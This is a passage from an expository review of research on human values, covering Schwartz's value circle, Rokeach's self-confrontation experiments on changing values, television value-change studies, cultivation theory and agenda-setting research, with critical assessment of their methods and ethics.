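The program places the points without using the theory. Researchers then try to draw boundaries around the items they had assigned to each value beforehand. Schwartz counted a region as confirming a value if the theory assigned at least 70% of the items in it to that value. To test the order of the regions, he counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn the observed circle into the predicted one. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 9!/2 = 181,440 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. An order that needs fewer than five swaps would arise by chance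 less than 1% of the time. Researchers can run the same check on any set of completed questionnaires, including those that language models fill in.

This kind of scaling places values on the map using only the order of their correlations, so adding 0.2 to every correlation would leave the map unchanged. Opposite values correlate less than neighbouring ones, but not necessarily negatively. In the 2012 data, the average correlation between two of the 19 values was 0.18, even after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to give high or low answers. "Conflict" between power and universalism therefore means that people who rate one highly tend to rank the other lower among their values, though many may still endorse both.

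### The evidence across countries

Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators gathered 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. Most samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94.

The ten separate values appeared less consistently. All ten had their own regions in only 29% of samples. In another 39%, eight did and the other two were mixed together. If a value also counts when it shares a region with its predicted neighbour, all ten appeared in 84% of samples. Ten samples matched the predicted order perfectly, the median sample needed 1.7 swaps to match it, and all but one fitted it better than chance.

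Allowing neighbouring values to mix is lenient, but the theory says that they blend into each other. The order of the regions is a harder test, because a theory with the wrong order would need many swaps to match the data, and the circle has strong support on this test. Later data extended this finding to 67 countries and 64,271 respondents. In the combined European Social Survey data from six countries (11,128 people), all 21 items fell in the region of their intended value.

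Countries also agree to a surprising extent about which values matter most. In 2001, Schwartz and Bardi compared average ratings from more than 60 countries. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism typically ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. A population could rank power first and still produce the same circle, because the circle depends on how ratings of different values correlate across people, not on their averages.

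The nine samples measured on the six-point scale in 2012 show a similar pattern. After centring, caring for people close to oneself had the highest average of the 19 values, at 5.41. Control of resources (3.05) and dominance (3.12) had the lowest, followed by tradition (3.67). But hedonism came third at 5.08, which may reflect the large number of students among the respondents.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared hierarchy by the functions that values serve for individuals and groups. Groups everywhere need members who help one another, and they have reason to discourage a hunger for power. However, people who want to look good would produce much the same order, since kindness is admired almost everywhere and greed is not. As evidence against this explanation, Schwartz cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to how important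 they said their values were. Those studies make it less likely that flattering self-description explains the differences between respondents, but they cannot rule out an exaggeration that everybody shares. For example, if all respondents added half a point to benevolence, its average would rise without changing any correlation.

Wording can change how a value ranks. In the British and Dutch pilot of the European Social Survey, achievement ranked ninth out of ten values, although it had ranked between third and seventh in earlier European samples. Schwartz suspected that the cause was an item about a man who wants to be successful and "likes to impress other people", which makes ambition sound like vanity. The final version describes someone who hopes that people will recognise his achievements.

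### Ranking or rating

Schwartz's choice of ratings over rankings was controversial among value researchers. Defenders of ranking want to see what people choose when values conflict, but Schwartz doubted that people weigh their values so precisely. He argued that people notice whichever value seems relevant and are only loosely aware of the others, and that rating each value separately after reading the whole list is therefore closer to how they decide. Ball-Rokeach and Loges disagreed in the same journal issue as his 1994 article.

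Schwartz's own theory makes his use of ratings awkward, because it holds that trade-offs among values guide action. He corrects the ratings to show relative importance, which Rokeach also wanted to measure. Rokeach had respondents compare the values themselves, while Schwartz has them rate each value separately and then calculates the comparisons.

His practical arguments are stronger. He cites a 1980 paper by Reynolds and Jolly for the statistical advantages of ratings. Ratings also allow longer lists, and a researcher can add a local value without changing the scores of the others, which is impossible with ranks. On the SVS, respondents can reject a value by rating it −1, which is useful across cultures because people in one country may aim for what people in another want to avoid. The PVQ lacks this advantage, because "not like me at all" can mean either indifference or hostility.

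Allowing ties is both a strength and a weakness of ratings. If a woman cares equally about health and social order, a ranking forces her to invent a difference. Hollen's finding that the middle ranks moved most between sessions suggests that people often do this. But if a man rates every value 6, his centred scores are all zero and the researcher learns nothing about his priorities. Such response habits are common enough to matter. When Schwartz and colleagues added a general answering tendency to their statistical model in 2012, it accounted for roughly 5 to 15% of the variation in each item on the six-point scale.

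Ranking prevents people from claiming to hold every value strongly, which limits one form of social desirability bias, though they can still put the most respectable value first. The Finnish and Israeli studies suggest that this bias affects ratings less than critics might expect, but they did not compare ratings with rankings.

Each side can also cite successful predictions. Rokeach's rankings of equality separated civil rights demonstrators from people who did not sympathise with them. The most impressive result for ratings comes from a German sample of 395 people, in which a measure of authoritarianism correlated at 0.54 with conformity and −0.40 with self-direction. But that measure includes items about discipline and obedience, so it partly repeats the conformity items. The results for behaviour are weaker. Among 3,210 South Africans, tradition had the strongest correlation with alcohol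 use, at −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in alcohol use between people.

These studies used different people and outcomes, so they cannot show which format predicts better. The case for ratings is still stronger for most purposes, because ratings allow several items per value and let respondents report ties. Rankings remain useful when respondents would otherwise rate every value as important.

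### Where the circle and the scales fit poorly

The predicted order fitted European and other Western samples somewhat better than those from the Far East and South America, and Schwartz accepted that the exact order of the ten values is not universal. Some words also mean different things in different places. "Self-respect" fell in the achievement region in only 36% of the 1994 samples, and "healthy" fell in the security region in 57%. Schwartz had considered an eleventh value, spirituality, but dropped it because it formed its own region in only 42% of samples.

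Schooling also affects how well the questionnaires work. Among Black South Africans and 12-year-old Ugandan girls, the PVQ did not clearly separate a few of the values, although it worked much better in these groups than the SVS had. Most of the evidence for the 19-value version comes from students and other relatively well-educated people in fairly wealthy countries.

The short scales have low internal consistency, which psychologists usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha runs from about 0 to 1 and shows how closely the items of a scale agree. For two items it is roughly 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between them. In the European pilot, alpha was 0.40 for tradition, so its two items correlated at about 0.25. One item was about religion and the other about being satisfied with what one has.

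Schwartz's defence is that he deliberately chose varied items to cover the whole of each value. The retest results partly support him. In the Israeli student data, tradition had an alpha of only 0.37 on the PVQ but a two-week retest correlation of 0.81, which would be hard to achieve if the answers were mostly noise. However, because the items are so varied, two people can get the same tradition score for quite different reasons. The four higher-order groups, which had alphas between 0.74 and 0.81 in the pilot, are safer for comparing individuals.

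The survey's methodologists also objected that most portraits contain two statements, one about what is important to the person and one about what he likes or wants, and a respondent might agree with only one. In a pilot experiment, respondents answered the two parts of three items separately. After correction for measurement error, the parts correlated between 0.85 and 0.95, so the double wording did little harm. It did not improve the measurement either, and the 2012 items avoid the problem by using single sentences.

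The refined model of 19 values fitted acceptably only after the researchers dropped nine of the 57 items, and they chose which to drop using the same data they used to judge the fit. Benevolence and universalism also appeared in the reverse of their predicted order in all 15 samples, with benevolence next to self-direction. The same reversal had occurred in about half of the earlier PVQ samples but was not typical of the SVS. The order of the two values therefore seems to depend on the questionnaire, which weakens any explanation that relies on universalism being closer to self-direction.

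It is harder to test whether the ten values leave anything out. In the 1990s, Schwartz invited local researchers to add values they thought were missing, and nearly all of the additions fell into existing regions. De Wet and colleagues instead checked whether the 21-item form covers Rokeach's values. They gave both questionnaires to 453 students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa, converting Rokeach's items to six-point ratings, and found that six of his values did not fit. They expect all six to fit the longer questionnaires, since the SVS contains them. They left out salvation because they feared that students without a Protestant background would misunderstand it, so their test does not cover the value that most sharply divided Rokeach's churchgoers from everyone else.

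## Experiments that try to change values, from the laboratory to television

Rokeach's lists and Schwartz's questionnaires record what people value at the time they answer. Rokeach also wanted to know whether he could change those values, partly because attitudes that shift in response to an argument or a reward often drift back. He thought this happened because the underlying values had stayed the same. If he was right, changing one value would change many attitudes, and those changes would last.

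### Self-confrontation, step by step

Rokeach's method, self-confrontation, shows people an inconsistency between their own value ranking and their view of themselves. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, set out the version that the Michigan State researchers used most. In a single session, each student

1. ranked the 18 terminal values,
2. guessed how students at the university would rank them on average,
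3. saw the actual average order for 298 students, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh,
4. heard the experimenter's interpretation, that students cared far more about their own freedom than about other people's, and compared the average order with their own,
5. stated whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and had been active in it,
6. saw how students with each of these positions had ranked freedom and equality,
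7. heard a second interpretation, that opponents of civil rights seemed to want freedom only for themselves, and compared rankings again,
8. answered questions about their reactions and marked which of their own rankings they were satisfied with.

The comparison by civil rights position made the message uncomfortable. Students who had taken part in the movement ranked equality fifth and freedom sixth. Those who sympathised but had not taken part ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and those who did not sympathise ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. A student who had put freedom near the top and equality near the bottom could see that her ranking resembled that of students who did not sympathise with the movement.

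The figures came from real surveys, but the interpretation went beyond them, because the list does not specify whose freedom a respondent is ranking. Someone who puts freedom first may want it for everybody.

### The theory of self-dissatisfaction

Rokeach thought the message worked by making students dissatisfied with themselves. Other theories of the time, such as Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, also explained change by an inconsistency, typically between two of a person's beliefs or attitudes, but which two depended on the situation. For Rokeach, the inconsistency was always between the self and how people saw their own performance in the situation. Researchers who induced people to act against their attitudes created an inconsistency, whereas Rokeach assumed that one already existed below awareness and that his message only revealed it.

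Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as fair-minded has ranked equality 14th, and the message suggests that fair-minded people rank it higher. She moves equality up rather than change her view of herself, because that view is more central to her than any single value. This implies that self-confrontation should change values only in a direction that suits people's existing view of themselves, so it could not make a convinced egalitarian care less about equality.

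Rokeach assumed that most college students saw themselves as democratic, tolerant and fair. McLellan acknowledged that nobody doing this research had yet tried to measure such self-conceptions. This made the theory hard to disprove, because researchers could explain a message's success by saying it matched how the students saw themselves, and its failure by saying they had misjudged the students.

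### Changes that lasted more than a year

In his most thorough experiment, Rokeach followed Michigan State students for almost two years. One group went through the whole procedure, and a control group only ranked the values. He tested both groups again after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. According to McLellan, the first group generally ranked both freedom and equality higher in these later tests, while the control group showed no similar change. By the last two tests, the first group's racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's.

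Rokeach observed some behaviour outside the experiment for up to 21 months. Students who had received the message were significantly more likely to act in support of racial equality, for example by joining the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, when it asked them to. This behaviour is better evidence than the rankings, because a student who remembers the session may rank equality higher to please the experimenter but has much less reason to join an outside organisation months later.

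An earlier experiment had compared the full message with a shorter one that left out the rankings by civil rights position. Both raised students' ranking of equality, the shorter one by somewhat less. After three months, students who had received the shorter message had changed their attitudes towards Black people and equal rights even less than the control group had. McLellan attributes this to fewer of them noticing their own inconsistency. That could explain a smaller rise in the ranking of equality, but not why the rise that did occur had no effect on attitudes, which in Rokeach's theory follow values.

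A variation by Waddell failed more clearly. He tried to make Black students at a southern university more militant by setting "a world at peace" against a new item, "black value system". He told them that students who put peace first seemed to care more about it than about the oppression of Black people. Immediately after the session, these students ranked the two values differently from the control group. Three and six weeks later there was no difference, and the message never affected attitudes.

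Waddell concluded that the theory had a weakness. McLellan replied that the students had probably never thought of themselves as opposed to peace. He added that they were being asked to give up a value they cherished, whereas Rokeach had only asked students to add equality to freedom. The reply is plausible, but McLellan made it after seeing the result. He attributed the short-lived change to demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Demand effects could also explain changes found in any experiment that measures values only once, immediately after the message.

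### Which part of the message does the work?

The procedure combines a student's own ranking, the rankings of other students and the experimenter's interpretation. McLellan separated these three elements in an experiment that began with 300 white students. They ranked the values, and three weeks later he randomly assigned each of them to one of five sessions. Four weeks after that, 287 of them ranked the values again.

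He predicted that students would need both the peer rankings and the interpretation. Because the value words are vague, he thought students would take their own rankings seriously only after seeing that the words described their peers' values sensibly. He also thought that few people would draw an unflattering conclusion about themselves unless someone stated it. Showing students their own ranking seemed unnecessary to him, since they already knew roughly what they valued.

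The table gives the average ranks at the end, adjusted for differences at the start. A lower number means a more important value.

| What the session contained | Students | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ranking, peer rankings and interpretation | 56 | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Peer rankings and interpretation | 57 | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Own ranking and peer rankings | 62 | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Own ranking and interpretation | 58 | 9.14 | 5.95 |
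| No attempt to change values | 54 | 9.42 | 5.75 |

Students who received the full message ranked equality 1.87 places higher than the control group did, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and freedom 0.88 places higher. The effect almost vanished without the interpretation or the peer rankings. Because the ranks have a fixed total, the other 16 values had to fall by a combined 2.75 places. Spread evenly, that is about a sixth of a place each, so it is hard to tell which values students ranked lower to make room for equality.

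The evidence is less clear on whether students need to see their own ranking. In the group given peer rankings and the interpretation, freedom rose by 1.42 places, but equality rose by only 0.82, which was not statistically significant. Equality also ended only about half a place higher in this group than in the two groups where the message failed, a gap of roughly one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

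The results count against the idea that students simply copied their peers, because those who saw the peer rankings without an interpretation hardly changed their own. The average student in this experiment had ranked equality tenth, so copying the average would not have raised it much anyway. Thinking about equality does not seem to have been enough either, because the students given no interpretation had to write their own interpretation of the figures.

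Ordinary persuasion remains a serious rival explanation. McLellan insisted that the experimenter does not persuade anyone and only helps students discover an inconsistency. But during the interpretation, someone in authority tells students what their rankings reveal about their character, so a persuasion theory would also predict that the method fails without it. Hollen had already raised the rank of "a world of beauty" with a plainly persuasive message, and the change persisted a month later in the subgroup he retested. McLellan reinterpreted this as self-confrontation too, arguing that the students probably saw themselves as concerned about ecology. By that reasoning, almost any successful message can count as support for Rokeach.

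Paris (1980), in *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, tried to separate the effect of inconsistency from that of peer influence. Only one of his four messages raised students' ranking of equality significantly compared with the control group. That message pointed to an inconsistency between students' values and their self-concept and used no outside information, whereas McLellan's message without peer rankings had failed. Showing students the rankings of a reference group had no effect. A close replication of Rokeach's original message also failed, which is a more serious problem for Rokeach. Peer rankings alone did little in both experiments, but the results conflict on whether the message needs them.

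A further test at Michigan State in 1972 changed the subject of the message. If the method works by exposing any inconsistency, it should work with other values and causes. One version replaced freedom with happiness and civil rights with labour unions, using real survey results that showed a similar pattern, and it had no effect. Another version replaced only freedom and kept civil rights, and equality rose over six weeks, although attitudes to civil rights did not. The effect therefore seems to depend on civil rights, perhaps because few other positions made students in those years feel as selfish as opposing them. However, the union message also gave students less to be ashamed of, because opponents of unions had ranked equality nine places below happiness, while opponents of civil rights had ranked it 16 places below.

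Cochrane and Kelly found no difference in dogmatism, neuroticism or several other traits between students who ranked equality higher after self-confrontation and students who did not.

### Does change run in only one direction?

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, tested the theory's most distinctive prediction. He took students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th and divided them by whether this low ranking was likely to conflict with how they saw themselves. Both groups then went through self-confrontation. Five weeks later, equality had risen significantly only among students whose low ranking was thought to conflict with their self-image. This is a better test than McLellan's reinterpretations because Grube predicted beforehand which students would change. Demand effects also cannot easily explain the result, unless the students who did not change were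 less willing to please the experimenter.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes how Maio and colleagues adapted self-confrontation to Schwartz's circle in 2009. Maio's team randomly assigned British students to messages favouring self-transcendence, self-enhancement, openness or conservation. Each student saw a made-up peer ranking with the target values first, read a short essay in favour of those values and wrote about why the peers might hold them. Overall, the target values rose in importance and the opposite values fell.

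As the circle predicts, the opposite values fell. But the range of targets is a problem for Rokeach, because few students can have had a self-image that called for more power, more kindness, more novelty and more tradition. Maio's experiment had no long-term follow-up, though, so a message may be able to shift values in any direction for an hour, with only the changes people find congenial lasting a year.

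*Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a review by Grube, Mayton and Ball-Rokeach (1994), found support for self-confrontation as a way to produce long-term change, but concluded that the psychological mechanism still needed clarification. The second conclusion is notable because two of the three reviewers had helped to develop this line of research.

### The Great American Values Test

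The students in these experiments had to sit through the whole message, but people watching at home can change the channel. *The Great American Values Test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) reports the results of using self-confrontation in a half-hour television programme. A 1984 conference schedule from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2024) lists the programme as a "made-for-research TV movie".

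Stations in the Tri-Cities area of eastern Washington broadcast the programme in 1979, while Yakima, the comparison area, did not receive it. The presenters explained how Americans had ranked Rokeach's terminal values, invited viewers to compare their own priorities and commented on the results much as the experimenter had at Michigan State. The programme targeted freedom, equality and a world of beauty, which the researchers connected with attitudes to racism, sexism and the environment.

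The researchers sampled residents of both areas and found out who had watched and whether anything had interrupted them. They treated interrupted viewers as a separate group, which makes sense because a viewer who missed the interpretation would have seen little more than a list of survey results. In McLellan's experiment, rankings without an interpretation had almost no effect. People who watched without interruption shifted towards the target values. Some weeks later, organisations whose causes matched those values wrote to residents asking for money, and the uninterrupted viewers gave more than people who had not watched.

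People chose whether to watch, so these comparisons are open to self-selection. Those who choose a programme about values may already be more willing to reconsider their own or to give to good causes. Measuring values before and after the broadcast accounts for differences in people's initial values, but not in how easily those values change. Donations are harder to interpret because there is no earlier donation to compare them with.

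Comparing everyone in the two areas, whether or not they watched, avoids this problem but dilutes the effect. If a quarter of residents watch without interruption and each moves equality up two places, equality's average rank in the area rises by only half a place. With 1,000 people surveyed in each area, that difference would only just exceed sampling error. If a tenth of residents watched, the rise would be 0.2 places, probably too small for the survey to detect. The comparison also has only one area on each side, so a local campaign or dispute in either could produce a difference unrelated to television.

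Comparing interrupted with uninterrupted viewers comes closer to a natural experiment, because a telephone call can interrupt viewers whether or not they are interested in the programme. But parents of small children are interrupted more often than other people, and bored viewers are more likely to get up and do something else. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best.

Demand effects are a smaller worry for the donations than for the rankings. Someone who has just watched a programme praising equality can guess which answers the researchers want on a values questionnaire. A letter from a charity weeks later contains no such clue, and anyone trying to please the researchers would have to donate money.

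### Who watches and who is affected

Media system dependency theory, which Ball-Rokeach developed with Melvin DeFleur in the 1970s, treats self-selection as part of what needs explaining. It starts from the fact that the media control information that people need to reach their goals. People may use television to understand themselves and their society, to decide how to act, or to relax. The fewer alternatives they have for reaching one of these goals, the more they depend on television for it.

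Ball-Rokeach and colleagues used this idea to explain both who watches a programme and who is influenced by it. A woman who learns about society mainly from television has reason to watch a programme on American values, pay attention to it and compare herself with what she sees. Her neighbour, who discusses such things at church or at work, has less need to watch, and if he does, he can check the presenters' claims against what his friends think. Someone who depends heavily on television, but only to relax, may still ignore this programme, so hours of viewing are a poor measure of dependency in this sense.

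The theory is plausible, but it makes the programme's effect harder to isolate. If dependency makes people both more likely to watch and easier to influence, viewers will tend to be easier to influence than non-viewers. A change among viewers then shows at most how the programme affects people inclined to watch it, and it might affect other people much less if they were made to watch.

### The ethics of influence without disclosure

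Television viewers had not volunteered for an experiment. They could switch the programme off, but they did not know that psychologists had designed it to change their values and would later compare their donations, so they could not consider this when deciding whether to watch. The psychologists kept it secret because telling viewers would probably have altered the result, but that reason does not justify the secrecy.

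The laboratory experiments used volunteers but were not open about their purpose either. McLellan told students he was studying how values and attitudes are related. When he called them back for the last test, he said he had revised the survey in response to their suggestions. The booklet he gave them at the end contained their own rankings and national averages, but did not mention that he had expected their values to change. A student whose ranking of equality had changed could have left without learning that the experiment was designed to change it.

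One defence of self-confrontation is that it presents true information and only helps people live up to standards they already hold. This defence depends on change going in only one direction, which Maio's results put in doubt. It also depends on the information being true, but Maio's peer rankings were invented. Russo and colleagues also object that such methods work by making people feel dissatisfied with themselves, and they recommend developing gentler ones.

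### Twenty-five later experiments

Russo and colleagues searched for experiments since 1992 that tried to change how important Schwartz's values were to people. They found 25, in 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. Most participants were university students, and more than half of the experiments tried only to strengthen self-transcendence. Researchers had participants think about their own death, remember a parent comforting them, list reasons for a value, or look at pictures of Chinese or Western culture.

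Most of the effects were small to medium. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In one experiment closer to ordinary viewing, scenes from the film *Into the Wild* raised universalism (*d* = 0.40) and lowered conservation (*d* = 0.53), while the control group did a puzzle. Participants completed the questionnaire right after the film, so the result could reflect a passing mood.

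Arieli, Grant and Sagiv ran a half-hour session in which participants read evidence about the benefits of caring for others, ticked off kind acts they had done, described one of them and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Participants then gave more importance to self-transcendence (*d* = 0.53), and in a separate experiment participants became more likely to help (*d* = 0.64). In another experiment, the change in values was still present after four weeks (*d* = 0.43).

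The only large effects came from a simulated space mission in China, in which volunteers spent 180 days in a sealed habitat. Benevolence rose by about two standard deviations and universalism fell by almost as much. Russo and colleagues took this as a sign that adapting to a new environment is the most effective way to change values. The study is very weak evidence for this because it had four participants and no control group, and the changes could equally reflect the participants getting to know one another.

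Nearly all the experiments reported success, which is a reason for caution. For two of Arieli's results, the review gives a statistical power of about 0.7, meaning a real effect of that size would reach significance about seven times in ten. If all 25 experiments had similar power, seven or eight should have failed even if every method worked. Larger samples would reduce the expected number of failures, but many of these samples were small. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished, in which case the true effects are smaller than the published ones.

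There is even less evidence on how long the changes last. Only two of the 25 experiments, Arieli's and Hirose's, tested people again after several weeks or months. In Hirose's, participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value, and their ratings rose immediately. After three months, ratings were still higher for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that political language in Japan at the time may have reinforced these values, but the experiment could not test that.

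Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, explain why the effect of a single message should usually wear off. A film or a conversation can bring a value to mind and lead people to rate it higher for a while. But people remember events that fit their established values better than events that do not, and they soon go back to judging things as before. A lasting change normally requires repeated reminders in the same direction, as when an immigrant meets the assumptions of a new culture every day. One event may be enough if it leads people to think the value through and connect it with many parts of their lives.

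Rokeach's results could fit this exception, since self-confrontation makes people examine what a value implies about them. His students kept their new rankings for more than a year, a much longer period than any of the 25 later experiments tested. Most television would more likely change values through repetition, because viewers rarely stop to examine their values but may see the same ones rewarded on screen for years.

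## Tracing the slow influence of television and news

Researchers cannot run an experiment to show whether years of repetition change what people value, because they would have to assign some children to a decade of television and others to none. The Great American Values Test measured the effect of half an hour of television. To study longer exposure, researchers have compared heavy television viewers with light viewers, compared the priorities of the news with those of the public, and scored the values in programmes.

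### Cultivation and the "television answer"

George Gerbner of the University of Pennsylvania began his Cultural Indicators project in 1967. According to his cultivation theory, the more television drama people watch, the more they think the real world resembles it. He thought ordinary experiments were unsuited to this question because nearly everybody watches television, which leaves no comparable group without exposure, and because its main effect may be to keep people's views stable.

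*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes the method. Coders record what happens in a sample of programmes. The researchers then look for places where television differs from official statistics, and write survey questions with one answer closer to television and another closer to the statistics. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 30% of characters committed or suffered violence. The official figure for the United States in 1970 was 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. The researchers therefore asked people to estimate their chances of being involved in some kind of violence in any given week, and counted "one in ten" as the television answer and "one in a hundred" as the real-world answer.

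The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. In several of the national surveys, heavy viewers watched more than four hours a day and light viewers less than two. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers gave the television answer. Heavy viewers with middle or high incomes came close to the 84% found among people with low incomes, so the differential for people with higher incomes was roughly 20 points.

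The real-world answer is far too high. A yearly rate of 0.32 crimes per 100 people is about one a week for every 16,000 people. A survey of victims gave a rate ten times higher, but that is only about one in 1,600 a week. "Some kind of violence" could also include a shove in a bar, which neither figure covers, so the question is a poor test of which viewers judge the risk of violence more accurately. It can still show whether heavy viewers expect more violence than light viewers, because both groups chose between the same two answers.

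### Does local crime explain the difference?

Heavy viewers also tend to have less money and less education than light viewers, which could explain their fear even if television had no effect. In a 1979 national survey, viewing correlated at 0.16 with an index of five questions about crime. The correlation fell to 0.10 when Gerbner's team controlled for sex, age, income, education, race, newspaper reading and closeness to a city.

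None of those controls measures how dangerous a person's neighbourhood is. People in a dangerous area have good reason to be afraid and to stay in at night, when they are likely to watch television. Two researchers in Canada, Doob and Macdonald, found that the link between viewing and fear was concentrated in high-crime city areas, and concluded that television was not the cause.

Gerbner and colleagues replied that the same finding supported their theory. They argued that people in such areas get a "double dose", once from the street and once from the screen, and called this effect resonance. They had no crime rates for their own respondents, so they used income as a substitute. Among city dwellers with low incomes, viewing correlated with the crime index at 0.13 after controls, and among those with high incomes the correlation was zero. But it was 0.12 among people with high incomes outside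 the cities, which is hard to explain by resonance because they presumably encountered little crime.

Their other new idea was mainstreaming, in which heavy viewing draws different groups towards a common outlook. White respondents who watched more television were more mistrustful of other people. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful on average, but those who watched more television were slightly less mistrustful (a correlation of −0.10).

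Both ideas are plausible, but together they can explain almost any result. Researchers can call it resonance if viewing is most strongly linked to fear in the most fearful group, and mainstreaming if the link is absent or reversed there. The 1979 survey found both patterns among people with low incomes. Viewing made no difference to their estimates of the chance of violence, but it was clearly related to the wider crime index among those who lived in cities. The theory makes a risky prediction only if researchers specify beforehand which pattern they expect.

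A later study, *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime*, answers the local-crime objection better because it accounts for actual crime rates. Its data include a survey of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents. People who watched local television news were more afraid of crime, and differences in local crime rates did not explain this. However, the finding concerns crime-heavy news, not drama, and frightened people may follow crime news more closely.

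### A small and stable correlation

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.107 between how much people watch and how they answer. If half the population are heavy viewers and half give the television answer, a correlation of that size means about 55% of heavy viewers give it, compared with 45% of light viewers. Viewing then accounts for about 1% of the variation in answers.

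The average has changed little over five decades, despite the arrival of cable and streaming. In *Cultivation and social media*, the same researchers (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) later analysed 66 samples of social media users and found a similar average of 0.123. The figures were higher where studies measured exposure to particular kinds of content.

Cultivation researchers can argue that these figures understate television's influence, since light viewers pick up its picture of the world from friends who watch more. But smaller samples gave larger correlations in the television analysis, a common sign that small studies that found no effect have gone unpublished. Combining 406 samples also cannot show what causes the correlation. If fearful people everywhere stay at home and watch more television, the average correlation will include that effect too.

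Most of this research also concerns beliefs about what the world is like rather than what is desirable. Someone who overestimates crime may rank family security no higher than someone who doesn't. Gerbner's colleague Nancy Signorielli came closer to measuring values with an index of views about women, such as whether a wife should work if her husband can support her. Heavy viewers gave more sexist answers in most groups, but less sexist answers among non-white respondents. Rokeach's "equality" is relevant to these attitudes, but they also depend on beliefs about what women and men are like.

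### Agenda-setting and what counts as important

Agenda-setting research examines whether the news influences which issues people consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues. They also measured how much attention each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that these voters used. The voters mostly named foreign policy, law and order, the economy, public welfare and civil rights. Their ranking of these issues matched the ranking by news coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.95.

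Two unrelated rankings of five issues would match exactly only once in 120 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But journalists may have followed their readers' priorities, or both may have responded to the same events. In 1968 Americans could learn about the Vietnam War from relatives in the army as well as from the news. The voters' ranking also pools the answers of 100 people, so the match does not show that any one of them adopted the priorities of her own newspaper.

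To test whether news coverage or voters' priorities changed first, Shaw and McCombs interviewed the same voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, several times during the 1972 campaign. The local newspaper's emphasis in June correlated at about 0.5 with voters' priorities in October, whereas voters' priorities in June correlated at only about 0.2 with the newspaper's emphasis in October. This suggests that the newspaper led voters' priorities more than it followed them, although the comparison again rests on a handful of issues in one city.

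People can change their minds about which issues are most important without changing their values. A woman may name the war as the country's main problem one year and inflation another, yet rank "a world at peace" and "a comfortable life" the same both times, because only her view of which is under threat has changed. Inglehart's four-item battery of "materialist" and "postmaterialist" goals was weak in this respect, since answers to it could also shift without a change in values.

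News coverage could still affect how people apply the values they already have. According to Oyserman's account, a month of crime stories could bring security to mind and lead voters to judge candidates by it instead of by equality, even if they still ranked the two values the same way. To show that the values themselves had changed, researchers would need to measure them before and after the coverage, with an inventory such as the RVS, and show that the change lasted after the coverage ended.

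### Scoring children's programmes from 1967 to 2017

Content analysis examines the programmes without questioning viewers. Coders can count acts of violence, but characters seldom announce their values. For *The Rise of Fame*, Uhls and Greenfield (2011) therefore had 60 adults rate how important various values were in five series, on a scale from 1 to 4. The adults read written summaries of each series and of one sample episode, without watching the programmes. The analysis covered 16 values, including fame ("to be famous") and community feeling ("to be part of a community"). Uhls and Greenfield subtracted each rater's average for the year from that rater's scores, much as Schwartz centres value scores.

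The study sampled one year in each decade, taking two programmes that were popular with children aged 9 to 11 that year. A later report, which UCLA Health's *Tweens and TV* summarises, added four programmes from 2017.

| Year | Programmes | Rank of fame | Rank of community feeling | Rank of benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | *The Andy Griffith Show*, *The Lucy Show* | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 1977 | *Laverne & Shirley*, *Happy Days* | 13 | 1 | 7 |
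| 1987 | *Growing Pains*, *ALF* | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| 1997 | *Sabrina the Teenage Witch*, *Boy Meets World* | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 2007 | *American Idol*, *Hannah Montana* | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 2017 | *America's Got Talent*, *American Ninja Warrior*, *The Thundermans*, *Girl Meets World* | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The 2011 article prints the same averages, to two decimal places, for 1967 and 1997 on 13 of the 16 values. Four different programmes are very unlikely to produce such a match, so one column probably contains a copying error. The 2007 scores do not have this problem.

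Fame rose significantly in both halves of the survey, each of which used one programme from each sampled year. But although having 60 raters makes the scores for the ten programmes more precise, it doesn't make two programmes representative of a decade. Suppose a fifth of popular children's programmes had always been about fame. There would be a 4% chance that both programmes in a given year were about fame, and a nearly one in five chance of this happening at least once in the five sampled years. A peak like the one in 2007 could therefore appear without any trend.

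The choice of programmes strongly affects these results. *American Idol* is a singing contest whose winner would get "fame and fortune", according to the summary that raters read, and *Hannah Montana* is about a teenage pop star. In 2017 fame still ranked first in the two reality shows, while self-acceptance, benevolence and community ranked highest in the two scripted ones. Reality shows made up half the sample in both years, so much of fame's fall from first to sixth probably came from replacing *Hannah Montana* with two scripted series about other subjects.

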